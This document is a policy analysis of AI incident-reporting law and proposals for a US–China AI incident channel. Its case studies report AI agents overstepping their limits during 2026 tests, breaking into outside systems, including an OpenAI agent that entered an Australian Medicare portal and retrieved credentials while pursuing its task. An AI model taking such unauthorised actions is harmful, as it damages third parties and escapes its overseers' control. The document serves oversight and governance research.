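For a warning system, the most relevant fault in many of these rules is that they require a report only after harm is confirmed. All four categories in the EU's definition of a serious incident require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is the only incident that counts without harm. (Gomez and colleagues quote a broader definition that also counts property damage, but it comes from section 1107, in the act's whistleblower chapter, and doesn't govern reporting.) A developer may find that its model's weights were copied out of its systems, or that a user is getting help with a weapon, but not be able to see what happens next. By the time it learns that someone was hurt, a warning may be useless.

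Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident, then setting the trigger at a stage someone can observe. The EU Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches partly does this, so the criticism applies less to companies that have signed the Code than to the Act itself.

Rules that assess incidents one at a time can miss a large harm made up of many small ones. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3, but millions of them together at level 4 or 5. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together.

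Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, reached a similar conclusion about the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which assumes that one system causes one incident. They point to Germany's fuel market, where prices rose as pricing algorithms reacted to each other without any agreement between sellers, and to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. In such cases, each company could examine its own system, find no malfunction and report nothing.

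Some thresholds are too vague to apply quickly. Before a company can report an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", it has to know which obligations apply, what breaches them and what a breach would look like in its own data. California's figures are easy to apply but so high that a cyberattack on 10,000 users that did real psychological damage could fall far below them. DORA uses lower figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption, and Gomez and colleagues recommend it as a model. China's thresholds are similarly concrete, but they also measure lost data and money more easily than dangerous knowledge.

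Other harms have no specific start or end date. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", or loss of a person's own judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Reporting criteria either require escalation every day, if they count such a continuing harm as an incident, or leave it unreported.

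Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alert when losses exceed a set limit. Companies and regulators would first agree on how to define a harm, then measure it continuously and report when its rate rises above normal by more than a set tolerance. In an invented example, if a regulator set the normal rate at 0.07% with a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the company would report once the rate passed 0.08%. With 700 million users, that is an increase from 490,000 people to 560,000.

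This would let a regulator see when a new model had made things worse, but the starting rate would become the accepted one, even if half a million people in distress ought to have prompted action already. The developer also holds most of the data, so without shared definitions it would in effect choose its own baseline. Gomez and colleagues call this wider problem "detection asymmetry", in which the company that can see a danger has the least reason to report it and those who could judge the harm do not see the danger.

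### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments regulate AI models built in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer by the survey's definition, and excludes the United States and China. Of the survey's 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 note that no rule exists and 27 describe an operative provision. Of those 27, 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

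The survey breaks each duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Only three provisions combine a deadline with a consequence. Two are European: Article 73, and a clause in the Digital Omnibus that sends some of the same reports to the AI Office instead. The third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours or face a corrective order. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany rely entirely on EU law.

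Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed imposes a binding duty to report incidents on the companies that build general-purpose models. Their provisions mostly cover others, such as banks, online platforms or government departments. South Korea has a binding AI statute, but its one incident-reporting provision is in voluntary guidance for financial firms. That guidance asks firms to report incidents with possible systemic effects immediately, even before they happen, so it is stricter on near misses than the EU Code. Under the Code, a near miss matters only if the company concludes that it has seriously undermined the case for the model's safety. South Korea was consulting on a notice for developers of high-performance AI when the survey appeared in August 2026.

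A country can have many provisions on general-purpose AI without requiring developers to report serious incidents. Australia has 45 such provisions and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on reporting serious incidents, and none of these binds a developer. So when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health portal, no AI-specific reporting law required the company to notify Australia.

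The survey probably makes some duties look weaker than they are and others stronger. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and carries a fine, and courts and regulators can decide whether a delay was undue, but the survey treats a duty with no fixed period as one that nobody can breach. It also counts the two European rules on high-risk systems as binding and in force. If the postponement works as described above, those rules will have no practical effect until December 2027, and Article 55 is for now the only binding duty on a model's developer in the sample.

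The survey also does not independently support the stress test, because Josephine Schwab and Caio Machado worked on both, and both works came out of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. The survey's counts come from legal texts, however, so others can check them.

### Where the reports go next

None of the main reporting laws requires a government to pass a company's report to a foreign government, except within the EU. EU national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They do so under the EU's rules for dangerous products, which include a rapid alert system between member states. The AI Act permits, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have confidentiality agreements.

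Even inside the EU, the country where an AI incident causes harm may not be told about it. A company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which must then inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Ireland had a serious incident in Portugal, the clause would require the Office to tell Ireland but not Portugal. Portugal might still hear about it through the general product alerts.

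California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and the list doesn't include foreign governments. New York's law doesn't require anyone to notify foreign governments either. A developer could therefore comply fully with both state laws without the federal officials who deal with other countries hearing about an incident. In China, a provincial cyberspace authority must report a major incident to the national authority within one hour, but the rules don't provide for notifying other countries.

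## AI incidents that crossed borders in 2026 and who was told

By late September 2026 the public knew of four cases in which AI agents run by American companies had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Only one, the June intrusion into an Australian government health portal, clearly had a victim abroad. OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, knew about it for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. The three older agreements could have required a warning only from the American government, and there is no sign that it knew of the intrusion.

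### Who knew about the Medicare breach

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the company's account of an incident in June. OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

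On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the case. Most of the dates below come from a timeline based on those messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) adds the date Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.

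| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
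| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The Australian government put the delay at 84 days, as reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That count runs from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the e-mail. Using one country's dates for both events gives 83 days. Time zones may also explain why TechRadar says OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. The documents show only that the security team had recorded it by the 12th, so OpenAI may have known earlier. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it e-mailed Australia.

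The first 54 days had a different cause. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach before the company's retrospective review, and Services Australia had not noticed it either. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

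OpenAI reported the breach even though it had no clear legal duty to do so and the chance of discovery (q in the first section's model) was low. It may have thought disclosure was right, or that the breach would become public anyway. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, and any of them could have told the press.

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The notice was still inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the e-mail that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the account it published 19 days later, it reported that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. This error mattered because an agency that believes its credentials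 are safe has less reason to change them.

Kwon told the Australian inquiry's hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The US Navy already follows this rule for incidents with Russia.

When a committee member asked why OpenAI had not called ministers, Kwon answered that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI's e-mail went to a Services Australia address where the public can report security weaknesses. Gallagher admitted that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The message did not go to the agency's security operations centre, which works around the clock.

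A proper contact point would have saved the time the e-mail lay unread, about a day and a half, and perhaps some of the week that passed before senior officials heard. It would not have shortened the 83 days before the e-mail was sent.

OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to tell the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the notice. If the date is right, OpenAI's security team had known for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

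On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that their developer or users did not intend, along with six reports. The Australian case did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting outside organisations on what it calls a slow track, for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a victim is still repairing its systems, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

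It is unclear whether any American agency knew. OpenAI's September statement, as IT-Online presents it, mentions none. California's law probably did not require the company to inform one, since nobody had been hurt, and New York's was not yet in force. The US government could have warned the Australian government privately, but the tabled documents make that unlikely. The prime minister's office and the cyber security coordinator, the offices most likely to have received such a warning, learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

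### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI published that report on 26 August. By then, it had had the Medicare breach on record for two weeks.

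The Straits Times calls Hugging Face an American firm, so judged by the victim's nationality, this incident stayed within one country. OpenAI, also an American company, still informed the EU's AI Office of the attack, presumably because EU law covers its models; Australia had no such law.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The public therefore did not learn of the earliest incident for at least three months. The organisations' locations are unclear, so this is not a confirmed cross-border case.

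Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the October hearing that after the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australian officials have no obvious way to check this finding.

The evidence on Google is the thinnest. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article in the small Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, mentions that one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It is unclear where those companies were or when Google told them. The article also calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's incidents in April.

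There were probably other foreign victims. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the Medicare breach as one of the highest-profile cases outside the United States, which suggests there were more. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 notified organisations does not show how many countries the victims were in, or therefore how many governments had an interest in knowing.

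Companies have found many of these incidents by searching old records, which is expensive. OpenAI told the hearing that its review went back to November 2025, cost more than $500,000 a day and used around 7,000 processors. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and no foreign government could carry one out, because the records belong to the company.

### The Medicare case under the three agreements

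None of the three agreements covers software, so testing the Medicare case against them means treating an AI agent as if it were a warship, a reactor or a virus. The dates below assume that OpenAI told the American government on 12 August.

| Agreement | Would the trigger apply? | Who would have to notify? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | No, unless it also covered private agents and systems inside a country | The United States, through an attaché | No deadline |
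| Early Notification Convention | Probably | The United States, directly or through an international agency | "Forthwith", with no limit in hours |
| International Health Regulations | Yes, on at least two of the four questions | The United States, and later perhaps Australia | 15 August for the United States |

The naval agreement fits worst. It covered navies on the high seas, whereas OpenAI's agent belonged to a company and the Australian government's portal was more like a ship in territorial waters. Even with a wider scope, the agreement would offer little, because it relied on both sides having witnessed the collision, and Australia did not know that an incident had occurred.

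The nuclear convention comes closer, because it explicitly covers the activities of private companies under a state's jurisdiction. If its list of facilities included the training and testing of advanced AI models, the first two conditions would hold. The third condition, a release, would correspond to the agent acting on systems outside the company's control. The fourth is open to dispute, because the agent's activity had crossed a border but it is unclear whether it was significant for Australia.

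The convention's test is whether a release *could* be significant. On 12 August nobody outside OpenAI had examined the server, where an unsupervised agent had run commands and written files, so on the treaty's wording Washington should have notified Australia. An American official could still have argued that the incident was not significant, since the portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, and Albanese later called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. As with a reactor accident, Washington would have decided whether the incident met the test.

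The other Australian sites would have been harder to classify. The material OpenAI's agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. OpenAI was unsure whether the information at the Victorian health department should have been accessible at all. If unauthorised access were the trigger for notification, the notifying state would have to interpret another government's access policies.

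The event would have met two of the IHR's four criteria. It was clearly unexpected, since press reports described it as the first known breach of a government system by a rogue agent, and it carried a significant risk of spreading to other countries, because the same company was running similar agents against websites in many places. Meeting two criteria is enough to require notification, so nobody would have had to settle whether the breach was serious.

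With the usual three days for assessment and notification, the United States would have had until 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's e-mail. But as far as anyone knows, American officials had nothing to assess in August, so the three days would never have started.

A strict reading might also give Australia a duty to report, because the IHR require a state to report events on its own territory, and the server was in Australia. The Signals Directorate learned of the incident on 15 September, so notice to an international body would have been due by the 18th. Albanese spoke publicly six days after that.

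A verification request might have helped more, though not immediately. If an international agency had read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and asked the American government whether the same agents had attacked anyone abroad, a first reply would have been due on 17 July. That was three days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, so the government would have had to reply that nobody knew. Repeated requests in August could have produced a better answer, provided that OpenAI responded to the government's questions.

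All three agreements put the duty to notify on states, so they work only if the facts reach a government. From 12 August to 10 September, only OpenAI is known to have had the facts about the Medicare portal. The United States could have complied with AI versions of all three agreements without telling Australia anything.

Before 12 August, even requiring the company to report incidents would have achieved little without better monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and that it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack the previous week within 48 hours. That one case suggests much of the delay was avoidable, though the company was then under intense scrutiny in Australia.

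### What Australia has done since

Australia has chosen to impose duties on the companies themselves. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review of how the government prepares for and responds to such incidents. Its *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting obligations, thresholds and pathways, and on what AI firms should have to tell the government. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

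The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review explains why nobody in Canberra noticed the intrusion or why the e-mail took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The November documents, released only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, are a better source on the delay.

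Albanese presented the outcome as mandatory reporting for AI companies, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation itself only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification is currently at their discretion.

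Another recommendation is to give developers who disclose near misses protections modelled on Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. A third is that officials consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The threat of prosecution could discourage companies from disclosing near misses unless the protections are broad.

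OpenAI is not expected to face penalties. According to HeadTopics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

A reporting deadline would have mattered in this case only if it ran from when the developer discovered the incident. A 72-hour limit, for example, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, the same date as under the IHR analogy, without the US government having to act.

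An Australian law would also protect mainly Australia. If an AI agent attacked a ministry in a country without such a law, the developer could still decide when to tell that country. The terms of reference mention Australia's part in work on common global standards for reporting AI safety incidents, but the recommendations would not require Australia to warn anyone else about what it had learned.

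## Proposals for AI warnings between states and the US–China channel

National laws cannot ensure that a warning reaches whichever country is at risk. That takes an agreement between governments, and researchers have proposed several since 2021. The United States and China took up part of the idea in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government published one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence requires reporting.

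### Four designs

The earliest of these proposals was for armed forces. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They worried about drones and other autonomous machines in places where rival forces meet, such as the South China Sea. A human officer can understand an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous system follows its programming even when its commander would have wanted something else. It can therefore provoke the other side without malfunctioning. The agreement would be a confidence-building measure, a step states take to prevent unintended war.

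Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, extended the idea to civilian AI and drew on different precedents. The first was the US–Soviet hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a runner to take its messages to the telegraph office. The second was the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which added a duty to notify. Ruhl proposed an AI version of both, using a new line or an existing one. He suggested that the arrangement could also cover advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems.

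In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, a company in a third country trains a system that starts accumulating money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. China notices and calls the United States. Because China is not responsible for the danger, its call is more like an IHR report of a risk abroad than an admission of its own accident.

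Ruhl also discloses that a fund he manages paid for CNAS's later study of the autonomous incidents agreement, so his support for that idea is not fully independent.

Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, published their plan after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Their channel would only carry messages, and using it would be voluntary. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a regulatory duty. They want civilian agencies to run the channel because they think military channels are especially likely to suffer when relations worsen.

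The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart. It lacks technical expertise, so it would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. The regulator could also lead instead of the ministry. The two sides would exchange information between emergencies to keep the channel working.

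Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls victim to misuse or compromise. The event must also endanger life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow harms, as well as hostile acts that have been attributed to a state. The exclusion for attributed acts could be hard to apply in the first hours of an intrusion, when the victim does not yet know who is behind it. If the intruder is an AI agent that a company has lost control of, that company's government may know more, and a message from it could prevent a wrong attribution.

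In September 2026 Godek and Elmgren proposed making incident notification part of a standing body, the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Through it, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and hold consultations and reviews afterwards. Appointed representatives would coordinate subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

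The proposals are modeled on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, which has no procedure for notifying accidents. The review after an incident is closer to the yearly US–Soviet naval meetings.

| Proposal | Model | Trigger | Parties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (2021) | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Unintended actions by autonomous military systems | States with such systems | Confidence-building measure |
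| AI hotline (2024) | 1963 hotline and 1971 accidents agreement | Civilian or military AI incidents; possibly major training runs and new military systems | United States and China | New agreement, or an understanding to use existing lines |
| Civilian channel (2026) | Nuclear, cyber and public health practice | Sudden danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | United States and China | Voluntary, but formally recognised |
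| Standing dialogue (2026) | 1998 maritime agreement | For the dialogue to define | United States and China | For the dialogue to settle, along with procedures |

### Why the proposals are mostly bilateral

Three of the four designs would not have helped Australia in the summer of 2026. Elmgren and Koh limit their channel to the United States and China because the two countries lead in frontier AI and because a small group has fewer competing agendas. They would let other countries join later.

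Researchers have done more work on shared criteria than on a wider treaty. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested are meant for any group of countries. The OECD has a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Elmgren and Koh suggest as one basis for a US–China notification form. A shared form would make it easier to add countries later, because an Australian official, for example, could read a notice written for China.

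The larger obstacle is political. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed dialogue with China in September but warned against letting it move towards global governance. Stan reports that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and that the United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

A treaty can require countries to warn each other about accidents without giving an outside body control over the technology involved. The Early Notification Convention, for instance, gives the IAEA no authority over how a country runs its reactors. That distinction may not persuade the current US administration, which rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations over fears of WHO influence.

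### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, in the first of the talks that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to in November 2023. The meeting did not produce a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Elmgren and Koh wrote in 2026 that there was still none.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. Fudan University (2026) published an optimistic assessment that the summit had moved AI talks into a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* contains more cautious views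 from specialists on the promise of the new channels.

Bessent's schedule for AI talks with China slipped. In late July, officials were still settling the dates of talks planned for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries since Trump returned to office. By late July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Xi was due in Washington on 24 September.

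On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted more transparency between what he called "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

Trump lowered expectations before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. In public remarks at the White House, Xi called for keeping AI always under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

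### One sentence in two versions

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses nearly the same words for this, with "AI" in place of "SI".

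SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept the usual term in its own text. The two versions probably mean the same thing, since the American government uses the new name for AI in general. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could claim that the system involved was not capable enough to count.

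Both governments also announced a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) placed it in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two sides agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications as well.

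The September wording is weaker than the notification mechanism Bessent had described five days earlier, which suggested that the governments would notify each other. It refers only to a communication channel, which both sides could leave unused without breaking the agreement. In Ruhl's terms, the two governments have agreed to build something like the 1963 hotline but have not accepted the duty to notify that the 1971 agreement added.

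Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. In fact, the published sentence leaves almost everything open:

- what counts as an incident, and whether near misses do;
- which office in each country sends and receives messages;
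- whether a government must report an incident, or answer when the other asks about one;
- how soon it must do so, and with what details;
- whether the recipient may pass the information to its companies or to other countries;
- what happens if one side stays silent.

The first of these may be the hardest to settle. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the breach by OpenAI's agent if the health portal it got into had been in a Chinese province instead of Australia, even with the same modest results.

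Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The breach would not reach that level or meet Elmgren and Koh's definition. Whether it met Bessent's national security test would depend on how Beijing regarded an American agent on a government server, which Washington would have to guess.

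Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought news of any incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Her example suggests that the channel needs more than one level, so that technical staff can handle an ordinary breach between themselves but also have a fast way to reach a president.

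### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the plan would give the two countries a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. They also expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He said the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "serious" was a small step towards a threshold for alerts, though it came from one government's speech, not an agreed text.

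Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, a day after the meeting, the United States had not yet published its own account and neither side had announced a major breakthrough.

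Bessent did announce one result on 20 November, but it concerned military use of AI. He told CNBC that both presidents agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account includes only the broader principle of human control. Eight days later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Even if both governments follow it fully, neither will be alerted by it when a civilian agent has escaped.

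It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there, so the two governments may count that conversation as the round. By the end of November, there was no public sign that they had agreed on what counts as an incident, named the offices at each end of the line or opened it. The next obvious occasion to do so was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year.

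### Must companies report to governments first?

Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. The Medicare case supports him, because there is no sign that American officials knew of the breach in time to warn anyone, even over a well-staffed line.

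Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility could cause confusion. They would start anyway, since AI risks are advancing rapidly, a channel takes time to build, and a voluntary one requires little of either country. American politics strengthens their case for starting now. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, and he has two years left in office, so waiting for a federal reporting law might delay the channel until at least 2029.

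Governments can also use a direct line to ask each other questions, even without a reporting law. If Chinese officials found an unknown AI agent in a hospital's network, they could ask Washington whether an American company had lost control of one. CAISI already has agreements with the major American developers to evaluate models before release, so it would know whom to call. As with the WHO's verification requests, the exchange would start from evidence found by someone outside the company.

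The answer would still be limited by what the company knows about its own systems. OpenAI took four days to connect the disclosed Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which is a long time for a government that suspects a foreign state of attacking its hospitals.

Triolo's side could add that a channel makes mistakes more damaging. If American officials honestly tell Beijing that they know of no lost agent, and a company finds one in its records a month later, Beijing has to decide whether the officials lied or did not know. Without the channel, they would not have given a false answer.

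The United States faces more of this risk than China does, because Chinese companies must report damaging cyber incidents within hours, while the American state laws do not guarantee that federal officials will learn of an incident. A Chinese official would therefore find it harder to claim not to have known, at least about damaging cyber incidents.

Earlier agreements took effect before domestic systems were in place. The International Health Regulations, for example, came into force long before most countries had the required capacity to detect outbreaks. They were still useful in the 2009 influenza pandemic, although the duty to report achieved little in countries without that capacity.

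Much of the disagreement disappears when the two uses of a channel are considered separately. Governments can use it to ask questions and deny attacks with the officials and company contacts they already have. A promise to warn each other of incidents will be worth little until companies have to report incidents to their governments. The only promise in the September sentence is to open a channel, so Elmgren and Koh are right that the two countries can do this before requiring such reports, as long as neither treats the other's silence as proof that nothing has happened.

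### Is a voluntary line enough?

Many specialists doubt that the two countries could have agreed on much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

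Elmgren and Koh also expect a voluntary channel to be easier to agree on. American officials may fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. China has less reason to do so if both governments believe they gain from the channel and neither gains an advantage over the other. Elmgren and Koh see signs of shared concern in Xi's warnings about "technological loss of control" and in an American executive order on oversight of frontier models that followed the limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

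The main reason to doubt a US–China hotline is that China has refused to take American calls in past crises. Ruhl favours a hotline but warns that setting one up is not enough, because both sides have to use it and a voluntary arrangement would not oblige them to.

Civilian hosts may offer less protection than Elmgren and Koh hope. Only three of China's eight countermeasures after Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan targeted military talks. The other five suspended civilian cooperation, including work on climate change and illegal drugs. In a similar dispute, a civilian ministry could also stop answering messages about AI.

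The new talks have already survived some strain. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, and China threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still discussed AI safety three days later. However, both leaders had strong reasons to keep that summit friendly, so it was an easier test than a crisis over Taiwan would be.

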